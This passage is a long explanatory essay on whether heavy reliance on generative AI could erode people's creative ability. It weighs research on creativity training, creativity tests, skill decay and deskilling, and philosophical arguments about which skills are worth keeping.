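# Can people lose creative ability when generative AI does the creative work?

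## What it means to call creativity a skill

Creativity is the capacity to produce things that are new and valuable, such as a poem, a proof, a recipe or a solution to a problem at work. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, music or computer code on request, can now do much of this work for people. Some observers worry that people who hand this work to AI will slowly lose the ability to do it themselves, much as a pianist who stops playing gets rusty. This worry assumes that creativity is a skill, which practice builds and long disuse weakens. If creativity were instead an inborn gift or a matter of inspiration, people would not need practice to keep it. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about which of these it is, and psychologists have tested for half a century whether it can be taught.

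### New and valuable

Most psychologists who define creativity call a product creative if it is new and has some value. The product may be an object, a performance or just an idea in someone's head. Novelty alone is not enough, because a random string of letters may be new to the world but have no value. Immanuel Kant warned of such "original nonsense" in 1790. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains, psychologists word the value condition in several ways, such as "useful", "effective" or "appropriate to the task at hand".

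The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new in all of history from ideas that are new to the person who thinks of them. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each worked out calculus, and whoever came second was no less creative for it. Questions about skill depend on the personal sense of newness, because a student who invents an argument that philosophers have known for centuries has still exercised creative ability.

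Many philosophers think the two conditions are not enough. In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes add a third, that the product must come about in the right kind of way. On their preferred account, this means through its maker's purposeful action. A walker might call a striking arrangement of stones on a beach creative, but will stop calling it that after learning that waves put the stones there, even though it looks just as good. If Paul and Stokes are right, anyone who calls a story creative is also assuming something about how it was made, and that assumption is less certain when a machine may have done part of the work.

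### Process and skill

People call products, processes and persons creative. The question about the process is what happens in the mind while someone is having an idea, whereas the question about the person is what lasting ability, or skill, they have acquired.

Psychologists have several theories of how the creative process unfolds over minutes and hours. Haase, Hanel and Gronau describe a common one in *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults*, in which fast, associative thinking produces ideas, slower and more deliberate thinking tests them, and the two alternate until an idea passes. They link these two kinds of thinking to divergent thinking, which is producing many different ideas from one starting point, and convergent thinking, which is finding the single answer or best solution that fits a set of constraints.

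Whether people can lose creative skill is a question about their abilities over years. *Creativity, Skill, and Achievement* (Rimmer, 2017) examines the kind of creativity that people attribute to Jane Austen or Marie Curie, which shows up across many situations and usually persists. It analyses this creativity as a skill, a capacity to produce new and valuable things other than by pure accident.

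The two kinds of answer are compatible. A physiologist can describe the order in which muscles fire during a tennis serve, a coach can describe how good the player is and how much training it took, and both can be right. Similarly, a line of verse may come to a poet through associations that no one controls, and it may come to the poet rather than a neighbour because the poet has spent twenty years reading and redrafting.

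If creativity is an acquired skill, long disuse should weaken it, and the loss should show over months or years. Describing creativity as a process, in which ideas arise by association and then pass through a filter, does not predict whether a poet will write better or worse next year. Separating the skill from the process also helps us avoid mistaking a bad afternoon for a loss of skill. Someone who has weak ideas that day may be tired, bored or stuck on the first thing that came to mind, and the underlying skill may be unchanged.

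Several philosophers argue that being creative takes more than ability, because we would not call someone creative who could produce new and valuable things but never did when given the chance. When the poet Arthur Rimbaud gave up poetry at 21, he may have lost the ability or only the wish to use it. Either loss can make a person less creative, but a test that people take because a researcher asked them to will mostly detect a loss of ability.

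### From the muse to the writing manual

The oldest recorded view is that creativity is not a skill. In Plato's *Ion*, Socrates argues that good poets do not compose by *technē*, the Greek word for a craft with methods that an apprentice can learn and practise. He says a god takes away their reason and speaks through them. Eighteenth-century writers credited nature instead. Edward Young wrote in 1759 that an original work "grows, it is not made", and Kant held that artistic genius is an inborn gift that cannot be taught or learned. Kant was speaking only of the highest achievements in the fine arts, and did not count even Newton as a genius. His claim could be true of such artists even if ordinary creativity can be taught.

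The philosopher Berys Gaut has done the most to answer this tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaut finds two arguments in Young and Kant. The first is that all learning is imitation and imitation is incompatible with creativity, so no one can learn to be creative. The second replaces "imitation" with "following rules". Gaut replies that the conclusion does not follow in either case, because the premises show at most that learning is not itself a creative act. A student could work uncreatively through a writing manual and still become a more creative writer.

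Gaut also rejects the premises. A child who learns to talk from its parents soon produces sentences it has never heard, so learning from others is more than copying. Some rules are algorithms, which fix every step and the outcome. Others are heuristics, rules of thumb such as "show, don't tell" for novelists or "draw the figure" for mathematicians, which leave plenty to the judgment of the person applying them.

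Gaut's positive argument starts from the view that creativity combines an ability and a motivation to produce new and valuable things through one's own choice and judgment. Some people can strengthen the motivation, for instance by coming to enjoy the work or earning praise for it, and some can strengthen the ability by practising and learning heuristics. So at least some people can learn to become more creative. This conclusion is only about gaining creativity and doesn't address what happens when people stop practising.

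The most interesting objection is that if skill means working towards a known goal, creative work does not seem to count as a skill. A carpenter knows what a table is before starting to make one, but a poet does not know the poem until it is finished. If the poet already knew it, there would be nothing left to create. Gaut and Kieran (2018), in *Philosophising About Creativity*, trace versions of this thought to R. G. Collingwood, Vincent Tomas and Monroe Beardsley.

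The reply is that a person can know the end in part. On Gaut's account, a creative person cannot be following an exact plan, but need only be partly ignorant of the end, the means or both. Someone who sets out to write a sonnet about a dead parent already knows the length, the subject and roughly what would count as a failure. The same is true of many uncontroversial skills, such as chess, where a player aims to win without knowing what the final position will look like.

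The reply is weaker for aimless doodling that happens to turn into something. Even there, noticing which accident is worth keeping seems to be a skill, and some artists create accidents on purpose. The musician Brian Eno made a set of cards, the Oblique Strategies, to introduce random disruptions into the work. Gaut and Kieran point out that people become less reliable as their work gets more ambitious, because they are working closer to the limits of their abilities. Creative skill therefore makes good work more likely without making it consistent. One dull story from a good writer is no sign of decline, so a researcher who wants to detect a decline needs many attempts or many people.

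### Does training work?

If people can acquire creative skill, training should improve it. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of studies, typically by giving one group a course in generating ideas or solving problems and then comparing its test scores with those of an untrained group. Meta-analyses pool the results of many such studies and express the gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread.

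In *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training* (2004), Scott, Leritz and Mumford pooled 70 studies and concluded that well-designed programmes typically work across different settings and groups of people. The average gain was 0.64 standard deviations, which is large for any kind of teaching. More recently, Haase and colleagues combined 332 results on ways to boost adult creativity and found an average gain of 0.53, which means that about 70% of people who tried one of these methods outscored the average person who did not. Haase and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and not failures.

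In *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024) reached a less optimistic conclusion. They gathered 169 training studies with 18,486 participants, including 48 unpublished studies that they had deliberately sought out. Their raw average gain was also 0.53. But the average was 0.58 in published studies and only 0.38 in unpublished ones. Among the published studies, the smallest tended to show the biggest gains, as one would expect if small studies that found little or no gain had gone unpublished. Four methods of correcting for the missing results gave estimates between 0.29 and 0.32. With a gain of that size, about 62% of trained people would outscore the average untrained person.

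Even this may be too high. Sio and Lortie-Forgues checked for four features of a sound study: random assignment of individuals, a comparison group that received some other training, a test before training, and enough participants to detect a modest effect. No study had all four. The 19 studies with at least three showed an average gain of 0.28, which fell to between 0.09 and 0.13 after correction for publication bias.

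Haase and colleagues saw no such bias, perhaps partly because they pooled a different set of studies, more than half of which tested something other than training, such as drugs. The direct gap between published and unpublished training studies is hard to dismiss, and the later analysis deserves more weight on the narrower question of training.

Newer reviews do not change this conclusion much. Gu, Ritter and colleagues, in *Fostering creativity in formal schooling* (2026), examined 101 school studies from 2005 to 2025 and concluded that many kinds of teaching can cultivate creativity. Their synthesis is qualitative, so it does not estimate how large the gains are or how many failures went unpublished. For younger children, *Enhancing children's creativity in early childhood education and care* pooled results and found sizeable gains in originality and fluency but no significant gain in total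 creativity scores.

So training probably helps, though by less than its advocates once believed. A more serious problem for the question of decline is that few studies checked whether the gains last. Only 23 of the 169 studies that Sio and Lortie-Forgues collected tested people again later, too few for them to calculate an average. Most of the studies that reported their timing gave the main test on the day training ended or within a week.

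Haase and colleagues found that meditation raised creativity scores by 0.66 standard deviations, as much as complex training courses did. In one of the meditation experiments, the session lasted twenty minutes, which is too short to acquire a skill. Scores evidently depend on a person's momentary state of mind as well as on lasting ability, and a test on the same day cannot separate the two.

### Bricks, bookworms and judges

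Everything above rests on tests, and the most popular is the Alternative Uses Test, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford devised to measure divergent thinking. People get a few minutes to list unusual uses for a common object. Suppose someone writes five uses for a brick:

| Answer | Kind of use | Rare among test-takers? |
|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | Building | No |
| Edge a flower bed | Building | No |
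| Prop a door open | Weight | No |
| Hold down a tarpaulin | Weight | No |
| Grind it up for red paint | Raw material | Yes |

The scorer counts five answers (fluency) and three different kinds of answer (flexibility). Originality depends on what other people write. If the scorer gives a point for each answer that fewer than one person in twenty offers, this list earns one point.

The three scores measure novelty and quantity but not value, the other half of the definition, so they don't show whether the paint would be any good. Kim and Runco note in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that "original and effective" has been hard to turn into a number. They propose a geometric mean, which gives zero to anything with no originality or no effectiveness. Simply adding the two would let a highly original but useless idea score well.

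The test also leaves out most of what a working novelist or engineer does, such as choosing which idea is worth a year of effort, drawing on deep knowledge of a field, and revising. Gaut and Kieran say such tests can capture only an element of creative potential. Sio and Lortie-Forgues cite a review of 70 studies that supports this. Divergent-thinking scores correlated with real creative achievement at just 0.17, so they account for about 3% of the differences in achievement between people. Yet 111 of the 169 training studies used only a divergent-thinking test.

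The Remote Associates Test measures convergent thinking. Test-takers see three words and look for a fourth that links them. For *shelf*, *log* and *worm*, the answer is *book*, as in bookshelf, logbook and bookworm. Having one predetermined answer makes the test easy to score, but it also means the answer is new only to the solver. Real creative work often has no predetermined answer, and sometimes no clear problem. The test also favours people with a large vocabulary in the language of the puzzle.

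Expert ratings come closest to real work. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, people make something, and a panel from the relevant field judges how creative it is, with painters rating paintings and published authors rating stories. This brings value back into the assessment. But the judges see only the finished work, so they don't know whether the maker could do it again or how much of it the maker did. If Paul and Stokes are right about process, the judges are partly guessing when they praise or score the work.

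None of these scores measures creative self-efficacy or homogenisation. Creative self-efficacy is a person's confidence in their own ability to produce creative work. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, and it can rise while ability stays flat. Homogenisation is growing similarity among the ideas or works of different people. Judges could admire each of a hundred stories by different writers even if all the stories had the same plot.

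### With help and without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does creative work with AI available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it without AI. Only unassisted performance shows whether the person's skill has changed. Since 2023, language models have scored at or above the level of the average person on the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for uses for a common object such as a brick. A list that someone wrote with a chatbot open may therefore reflect the chatbot's ability more than the writer's.

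Using help is not in itself a loss. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people hand a mental task to something outside the head, and a shopping list is a harmless case. Three different things can go wrong with the skill, though, and people often run them together:

- Skill decay is the loss of an acquired skill after a period of little or no use. A woman who spoke good French at 18 and has hardly used it since finds at 40 that she cannot follow a conversation. No machine need be involved.
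- Deskilling is the loss of a skill in people who once had it, because a tool or a reorganisation of work has taken over its exercise. A driver who parallel-parked for twenty years buys a car that parks itself, and some years later makes a mess of it in a rental.
- Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill in the first place, because a tool did the work during training. The driver's son learns in the self-parking car and has never parked any other way.

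To detect decay or deskilling, a researcher needs to know how well people did before they used the tool and how similar people without it fared over the same period, since skills can change for many reasons. A before-and-after test would miss never-skilling. The son's parking has not got worse, and the shortfall appears only when he drives an ordinary car and is compared with people who learned in one.

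## The argument that AI use will erode creative ability

The argument for expecting a decline has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Creative ability depends on practice, so people who practise less lose some of it.
2. When people use AI for creative work, the AI does much of what would have been their practice.
3. Nothing else they do makes up for the practice they miss.
4. So their creative ability falls.

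The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but they may be true of only some people. A novelist who asks a chatbot for synonyms still does nearly all the work of writing a novel, whereas a student who hands in a chatbot's essay gets almost no writing practice. For people who are still learning, the argument implies that their ability won't grow as it would have done. The argument also does not establish how fast or how far ability falls.

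Several kinds of evidence bear on different steps:

| Evidence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pilots and doctors whose work was partly automated | Premise 1, in other skilled work: do trained people get worse at what a machine now does for them? |
| A week of creative tasks with ChatGPT, then none | The conclusion, after a week |
| Brief AI help with ideas, word puzzles and arithmetic, then none | The conclusion, after brief use |
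| Writing with a chatbot and then writing alone | Premise 3: do people learn enough from the chatbot to make up for what they didn't write? |
| Professional writers and freelancers | Premise 2: how much do they still practise? |
| Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation | Premises 1 and 3, in other skills and over years |
| Painting after photography, and Go after AlphaGo, a program that beat top human players | Premise 3: do people find new things to practise? |

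### Does creative ability need practice?

For skills in general, the first premise has good support. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development?* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which skilled performance declined after a period of disuse, more so in tasks that demand thinking than in mainly physical ones. People can also stop using one part of a skill while still doing the task. A surgeon whose AI assistant points out the anatomy still operates every day but gets less practice at identifying it unaided. Because the operations keep going well, the surgeon may not notice any loss. A writer who takes plots from a chatbot but writes all the sentences could be in the same position.

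Creative ability may not be purely a skill, though. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, which are learned behaviours such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and attention. They expect people who hand a whole task to AI to lose the skill or fail to acquire it. But they think basic abilities may hold up better because they are hard to change. For example, people who do brain-training exercises mostly get better at the exercises themselves.

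Creative ability is probably a mixture of learned skills and basic abilities. Writing dialogue is a learned skill, while keeping several ideas in mind and looking for a link between them depends on working memory. The more creative ability depends on basic abilities, the less disuse should harm it. If a creativity course raises scores by only about 0.3 standard deviations, missing that much practice shouldn't lower them by much either. But twenty years of writing may build far more ability than a course does, so an experienced writer who stops practicing could lose more.

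### Sternberg's early version

In *Do Not Worry That Generative AI May Compromise Human Creativity or Intelligence* (2024), the psychologist Robert Sternberg, an early proponent of the argument, held that the damage had already happened. He thought that people who let generative AI do their creative work risk losing their creativity, much as muscles waste without exercise. They might not notice the loss, because they may come to overrate mediocre work or regard what the AI produced as their own. He thought they might miss creativity as little as most people today miss the ability to forage for food.

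Sternberg conceded that losing penmanship, spelling or mental arithmetic could be acceptable if people turned to more important things. But he thought that losing creativity could do humanity lasting harm.

The article contains no measurements of creativity in people who use AI. Its examples come from other skills, and some of them are weak. Sternberg mentions that foreign-language enrolments fell at a record rate between 2016 and 2021, but that was before ChatGPT came out, and he says the reasons are varied. He also uses the example of hunting, but most adults in rich countries never learned to hunt, so they have not lost the skill. He argues that schools were suppressing creativity long before chatbots existed, because standardised tests give students no reason to use it. If he is right, a fall in creativity among young people would not by itself show that AI was the cause. In a later article,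 Preiss and Sternberg (2025) treat the outcome as still open and say it depends on education as well as technology.

### The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis

Independent researchers Ravi Gupta and Shabista Shabista make the most detailed version of the argument in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (2026). They propose that habitual use of generative AI for creative tasks causes measurable declines in people's ability to produce ideas, the variety of those ideas, and their confidence in their creative ability (creative self-efficacy). They support the hypothesis mainly by analogy with calculators, search engines and satellite navigation, report no new data, and describe it as theoretical and untested.

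From those technologies they derive a cycle of five steps. Here it is with a songwriter as the example:

1. **Initial augmentation.** The tool lets people do more than they could alone. The songwriter gets ten usable choruses in a minute.
2. **Behavioural adaptation.** People rely on the tool more and do less of the thinking. The songwriter now begins every song by asking for choruses.
3. **Reduced practice.** The underlying skill weakens because people exercise it less.
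4. **Dependency reinforcement.** As their own skill weakens, the tool's advantage over them grows, so they have more reason to use it. The songwriter's own choruses now look poor beside the AI's.
5. **Capacity atrophy.** After long enough, people do measurably worse without the tool.

The fourth step goes beyond the basic argument: people who have lost some skill then practise even less, so their skill declines further.

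Gupta and Shabista suggest four ways AI help could weaken creative ability. One is that ready-made ideas let people skip the hard work of suppressing obvious answers and searching for less obvious ones.

Using AI may also lower people's tolerance of ambiguity. Creative work often starts with an uncomfortable period in which nobody knows what the piece will be, and a tool that produces a draft in seconds cuts this short. Part of the loss would be in willingness to keep going, since someone who gives up after five minutes will produce less even if ideas come as easily as before.

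A third mechanism is displaced self-efficacy, in which people credit the AI for work they made with it and lose confidence in themselves. Sternberg feared nearly the opposite, that people would claim the AI's work as their own. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) cites an experiment that provides some evidence for displacement. People assigned themselves 48% of the responsibility for ideas they had produced with ChatGPT, versus 64% in a comparison condition.

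The remaining mechanism is weaker judgement. People learn to tell good ideas from bad ones by producing many and seeing how they turn out. If the AI produces the ideas, people may get less of this experience and become worse at judging the AI's work too.

Gupta and Shabista expect the strength of these effects to depend on four things. They expect more harm from longer and heavier use, and from tools that deliver a finished product rather than support a person's own work. They think novices are more at risk than experts, although experts who stop practising could also decline. They also expect people who monitor their own abilities, and limit their AI use in response, to lose less. All of this is plausible, but it also makes it easy for defenders of the hypothesis to explain away a study that finds no decline by saying that it was too short or its participants too expert.

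The hypothesis makes four predictions:

- Over two years, heavier users of AI creative tools will show larger declines in unassisted divergent thinking, after allowing for their starting scores.
- A drop in unassisted creative practice will account for the link between AI use and decline.
- Creative self-efficacy will fall faster among heavy users than among light users.
- Brain scans of heavy users will show less grey matter, or weaker connections, in regions associated with creativity.

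To test them, Gupta and Shabista propose recruiting people before they start using AI tools, then testing them repeatedly, with and without AI, over two to four years. Comparing heavy and light users at a single point in time could mislead, because less creative people may be more drawn to AI in the first place.

The prediction about practice is the most informative of the four, because if heavy users got worse while practising as much as ever, the argument would be wrong about the cause. The prediction about self-efficacy could come true without any loss of ability, and a difference in grey matter would not show that anyone creates less well. None of the predictions concerns tolerance of ambiguity or judgement, so they would leave two of the four mechanisms untested.

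Even the proposed study could not fully establish whether AI use causes creative ability to decline. Someone who is losing interest in painting might paint less and use image generators more, and a researcher could mistake the loss of interest for an effect of the AI. Random assignment would solve this, but it would be hard to get people to keep to their assigned AI use for two years.

In the wider literature covered by *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), the support for long-run creative erosion comes largely from theoretical models and discussions of how to design AI tools.

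### How fast would skill fall?

A toy model shows why this question is hard to study. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that people lose 2% of their creative skill every week and regain some through practice:

next week's skill = 0.98 × this week's skill + practice

Suppose someone has a skill of 100 and loses 2% of their skill each week, so practice that adds 2 points a week keeps it steady. If this person starts using AI and practises half as much, their skill falls to 99 after one week and about 67 after a year. The decline slows because 2% of a smaller number is a smaller loss, and skill levels off at 50, where the weekly loss of 1 point equals the weekly gain from practice.

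Gupta and Shabista's fourth step would make things worse. Suppose practice also shrinks as skill shrinks, so that each week it is worth only 1% of current skill. There is then no floor:

| Time since practice halved | Skill if practice stays at half | Skill if practice keeps shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 99 | 99 |
| 4 weeks | 96 | 96 |
| 6 months | 80 | 77 |
| 1 year | 67 | 59 |
| 2 years | 56 | 35 |
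| Eventually | 50 | 0 |

In the first month it is almost impossible to tell a mild decline from a ruinous one, and either would be hard to detect after a single week. If people's skill varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, a researcher comparing a group on half practice with a group on full practice would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point difference. Testing everyone beforehand would reduce that number, but the study would still need at least hundreds of people. After a year, ten people in each group would be plenty.

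A week-long study that finds no loss of creative ability is very weak evidence against slow decay. A large drop within a week would more likely come from fatigue, lower motivation or getting stuck on the AI's suggestions than from slow decay, which would not have had time to do so much.

Economic modellers have worked out more general versions of the argument. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) proves that, in its model, more AI assistance shifts the whole long-run distribution of skill downwards. The model assumes that AI help and human effort are perfect substitutes, so that people with more help try less, and that skill depends on effort. These assumptions are close to the first two premises of the erosion argument, so the proof cannot establish whether those premises are true of songwriters.

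*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who can learn both from the AI's output and from doing the job themselves when the AI fails. In this model, workers who are less skilled than the AI lose skill if their engagement is below a certain threshold and gain skill if it is above. If the songwriter in the toy model also learns 1 point's worth of skill a week from reading the AI's choruses, that replaces the lost practice and skill stays at 100. Only experiments can show whether people learn that much from AI.

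### Ferdman on hostile environments

If lost practice is the problem, people could practise without AI. Gupta and Shabista recommend this, comparing it to exercise in a world with cars. They suggest that people hold regular AI-free sessions and come up with their own ideas before consulting a chatbot.

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (*AI & Society*, 2025), the philosopher Avigail Ferdman argues that people develop their abilities in response to their surroundings. Ferdman thinks it is unrealistic to rely on willpower to keep practising, because only "virtuous superheroes" would do so in surroundings that discourage it.

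Ferdman distinguishes ordinary skills, such as basket-weaving or coding, from core human capacities: to know, to create, to form relationships and to exert one's will. Ferdman argues that people can lose an ordinary skill without harm, but that losing a core capacity is always bad because exercising these capacities is part of what makes a life go well. In an example Ferdman borrows from other philosophers, standing on the summit of Everest is an achievement for someone who climbed it but not for someone who arrived by helicopter.

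On this account, people build a capacity slowly, by trying, failing and adjusting. They also need other people to pass on the know-how and a sense that the capacity is worth having, and they need to start things themselves rather than just react to prompts.

Surroundings can make it easier or harder for people to use their capacities. A library, for instance, encourages reading. Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" when they offer little encouragement of this kind and also deter people from making up for the lack. Ferdman's main example is the AI personal assistant. Someone who lets it plan every day follows plans instead of forming them. Ferdman accepts that handing over a task is harmless if it frees people to use their capacities elsewhere, but sees a danger when one tool that is always available takes over many activities at once.

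A junior copywriter at an advertising agency, for example, might once have learned by writing fifty bad slogans while a senior colleague explained what was wrong with them. If AI now writes the first drafts, the junior loses the practice, the criticism and the company of someone who cares about good slogans. Practising at home would not replace the criticism or the company. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) raises the same worry about companies in general, that junior staff who miss this formative work may never develop the judgement to see when an AI's output is wrong, and that the company may not notice until it faces a truly new problem.

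Ferdman also describes a social spiral in which people who develop a capacity only shallowly do not learn to value mastery, so they do not pursue it. As fewer people value mastery, newcomers have fewer people to learn from.

In *Losing Our Voice?*, Robbins and Blundell (2025) argue that people cannot escape the effects of generative AI by not using it. They expect readers to suspect that a machine wrote these people's work, clients to pay less for it, and some people to stop trying because AI has set too high a standard. These are losses of trust, income and motivation rather than of skill, but anyone who gives up writing because of them also stops practising the skill.

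Ferdman's argument is a reason to believe the third premise, that nothing else makes up for lost practice. The article does not measure whether any actual workplace or school is hostile in this sense. If the surroundings cause the decline, a light user of AI in an office where nobody writes unaided might decline as well, and studies that compare heavy and light users would miss it.

### Practising selection instead

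People who create with AI write instructions, compare results, throw most of them away and revise the rest, which may also be creative practice. Programmers who use AI work in a similar way. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes a 2024 study in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, spent less time writing code and more time checking it.

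Selecting ideas is part of creativity, and it may be the part that people still have to do themselves. In UConn Today's *Neag School Researcher Finds That Human Creativity Still Matters* (January 2026), the creativity researcher James Kaufman says that AI is much better at producing ideas than at judging them. If so, people who use AI might stay good at judging ideas while getting worse at producing them. The Alternative Uses Test would detect only the decline in producing ideas.

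Writers disagree about whether people can keep their creative judgement if they stop producing work themselves. Gupta and Shabista think judgement depends on having produced many ideas oneself. The blogger carlolc, in *No, AI won't deskill students*, a post from mid-2026, replies that judging and producing are separate skills, just as a good football coach may be a mediocre player and a good editor may be unable to write a novel. Carlolc accepts that producing work trains judgement but says people can also train it by judging work they didn't produce, if someone corrects their mistakes.

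An editor finds out from authors, colleagues and sales when a judgement was bad, but someone at home picking one of four AI images usually gets no such feedback.

Mikeda argues that AI users get plenty of practice at predicting how the AI will respond and at polishing its output, because they see the results immediately. They get much less practice at deciding what they want before they start, exploring alternatives, judging whether the result is original and reflecting on it afterwards. Originality is especially hard for them to judge because they can see whether a story is well written but not whether thousands of other users got nearly the same one.

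If Mikeda is right, AI users practise selection but neglect novelty, which is half of the standard definition of creativity. Mikeda presents this as a theory and has not tested it. Most of the studies it draws on are about writing and generating ideas, so the theory may not hold for music or design.

### Does it matter if nobody needs the skill?

Carlolc also accepts that some abilities will fade but denies that this is a loss. Few people can still do long division on paper with confidence, and few need to. Carlolc argues that if AI is not good at a task, people who rely on it will produce bad work and get bad marks, which pushes them to learn the skill. If AI is good at the task, they no longer need the skill and lose nothing by letting it go.

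Carlolc makes exceptions for children, who may need to form some habits before a machine does everything for them, and for people such as pilots and surgeons, who must be ready to take over at once when equipment fails. Carlolc also admits that the pressure to learn disappears when teachers give good marks to fluent but empty work.

Macnamara and colleagues partly agree, saying that people may not need to maintain a skill if AI becomes nearly perfect at the task in nearly all circumstances. But they warn that people can lose a skill without noticing, because their results with AI stay good. Someone who has lost a skill this way feels no pressure to relearn it until the AI fails.

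There is some evidence that people still need creative skill when a capable AI is available. In *Generative AI Does Not Erase Individual Differences in Human Creativity*, people wrote stories on their own and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on their own tended to score about 0.42 standard deviations higher with the AI. A second study found a similar link (0.39) between general creativity and performance on different creative tasks with AI.

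These are correlations, so they do not show that someone who lost creative skill would also do worse with AI. Intelligence may help people both with and without AI, and it predicted assisted performance in the second study almost as well as creativity did. The link could also weaken as models improve and the results depend less on the user.

A reader of carlolc's post objected that people still benefit from lifting weights even though a machine can lift them. On this view, writing essays builds mental abilities that are useful for many other things. The evidence on cognitive training that Cash and colleagues cite counts against this, because people mostly improve at the task they train on. Essay writing may be broader than a brain-training exercise, but the reader would have to show that.

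A more basic difficulty is that carlolc considers only skills that people need to get something done. He mentions that people also value skills for pleasure, independence and a tie to a tradition, but sets these reasons aside, though they are a large part of why people write songs or paint. Robbins and Blundell make a similar point about expression. A man who lets a chatbot write to his wife may send a better love letter, but he loses some practice at telling her what he feels. They appeal to the reader's intuition that this ability is valuable, and add that self-expression is central to human social life.

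### Which skills are worth keeping?

Appiah thinks most deskilling is benign and gives several reasons why losing a skill can be acceptable. Telegraph operators' fluency in Morse code became useless when the telegraph lines disappeared. People don't miss scrubbing laundry by hand. When a Boston bakery automated its ovens, the work took less craft and paid less, but it was less punishing, and a wider range of people could do it.

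He calls deskilling "erosive" when people lose basic abilities by relying too much on tools and gain nothing in return. This leaves them helpless when the tools fail. It may be enough for a few people to keep such abilities in reserve, which is why the US Naval Academy went back to teaching some officers-in-training to navigate by the stars.

He is most troubled by "constitutive" deskilling, the loss of capacities that make us human, which he says include judgement, imagination and empathy. People use these capacities every day, so a few specialists cannot preserve them for everyone else. He expects the damage to be gradual, with shallower conversation and more stock phrases where people would once have searched for the right word.

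Creative work does not fit neatly under any one of these headings. In nineteenth-century Europe, middle-class people who loved music usually had to play it themselves, and they played symphonies at home as piano duets. After the gramophone arrived, fewer people played, but listeners could hear far more music. Appiah counts this as a gain in breadth and a loss of depth. By the same reasoning, a novelist loses little by letting AI write the publicity copy but may lose a good deal by letting it invent the characters.

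A narrower proposal is to protect only fundamental skills. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference paper, defines these as the skills that make up individual or collective human autonomy. They include the general capacities people need to make informed decisions about their lives, the skills needed for democratic decision-making, and the capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral thinking. The paper's four arguments for this view concern unhealthy dependence on machines, the value of autonomy, the right to an open future, and the possibility that an electromagnetic pulse could knock out electronic devices.

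Creativity is not on that list. Creative skill would not easily qualify as something AI cannot simulate, because AI can already produce convincing stories and pictures. It might qualify as part of making decisions about one's life, since people who cannot imagine alternatives have less to choose from. That would justify protecting the ability to imagine different ways to live, but probably not the ability to write a sonnet. Ferdman would protect creativity in general, because on the perfectionist view it is valuable in itself.

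## Pilots and doctors whose work was partly automated

The argument that AI will erode creative ability assumes that people lose ability when they practise less. The best evidence on lost practice comes from outside the arts. Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring how fast unused skills fade, and airlines and hospitals automated parts of skilled jobs before ChatGPT came out. Pilots and doctors are useful cases because, like a writer with a chatbot, they keep working while a machine does part of the job.

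### How fast unused skills fade

Researchers who study skill decay usually train people in a task, wait for days or months, and then test them again. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled results from 53 articles of this kind. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, lists their estimates by length of disuse:

| Time without use | Average loss (standard deviations) | Number of results |
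|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | None | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 |

A loss of one standard deviation takes someone from the middle of the newly trained group to about its 16th percentile. Elsewhere Tatel gives the loss after more than a year as 1.40 standard deviations, but each figure is based on only three results. The loss is probably smaller in the middle of the table because researchers tested different tasks at different intervals, since people presumably don't regain a skill between the second week and the third month.

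*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), by Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, is a much larger analysis, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers only skills that involve physical movement, such as surgery, golf and flying. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for every month without regular use, and speed fell by 0.06. People had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

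Physical skills faded much more slowly at first than the 1998 figures suggest. Tatel reanalysed the older literature using only physical skills and found that accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, instead of about 1. Tatel suspects that tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables explain much of the difference.

Other comparisons also suggest that mental skills fade faster. In the 1998 analysis, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on mainly mental tasks and 0.75 on mainly physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a separate meta-analysis, also links greater mental demands to greater decay. But Tatel found that people retained complex physical tasks better than simple ones. They also retained real-world tasks better than laboratory ones, with accuracy falling by about 0.05 standard deviations a month on real-world tasks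 and about 0.16 on laboratory tasks. Plotting a novel is a complex, real-world mental task, so these findings don't clearly predict how fast a novelist would lose the ability.

Most of these studies are of people who have almost stopped using a skill, whereas automation usually leaves people some practice. Even a little practice seems to help. Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month, when people had occasional chances to perform the task, although in some studies the chance was just an earlier test.

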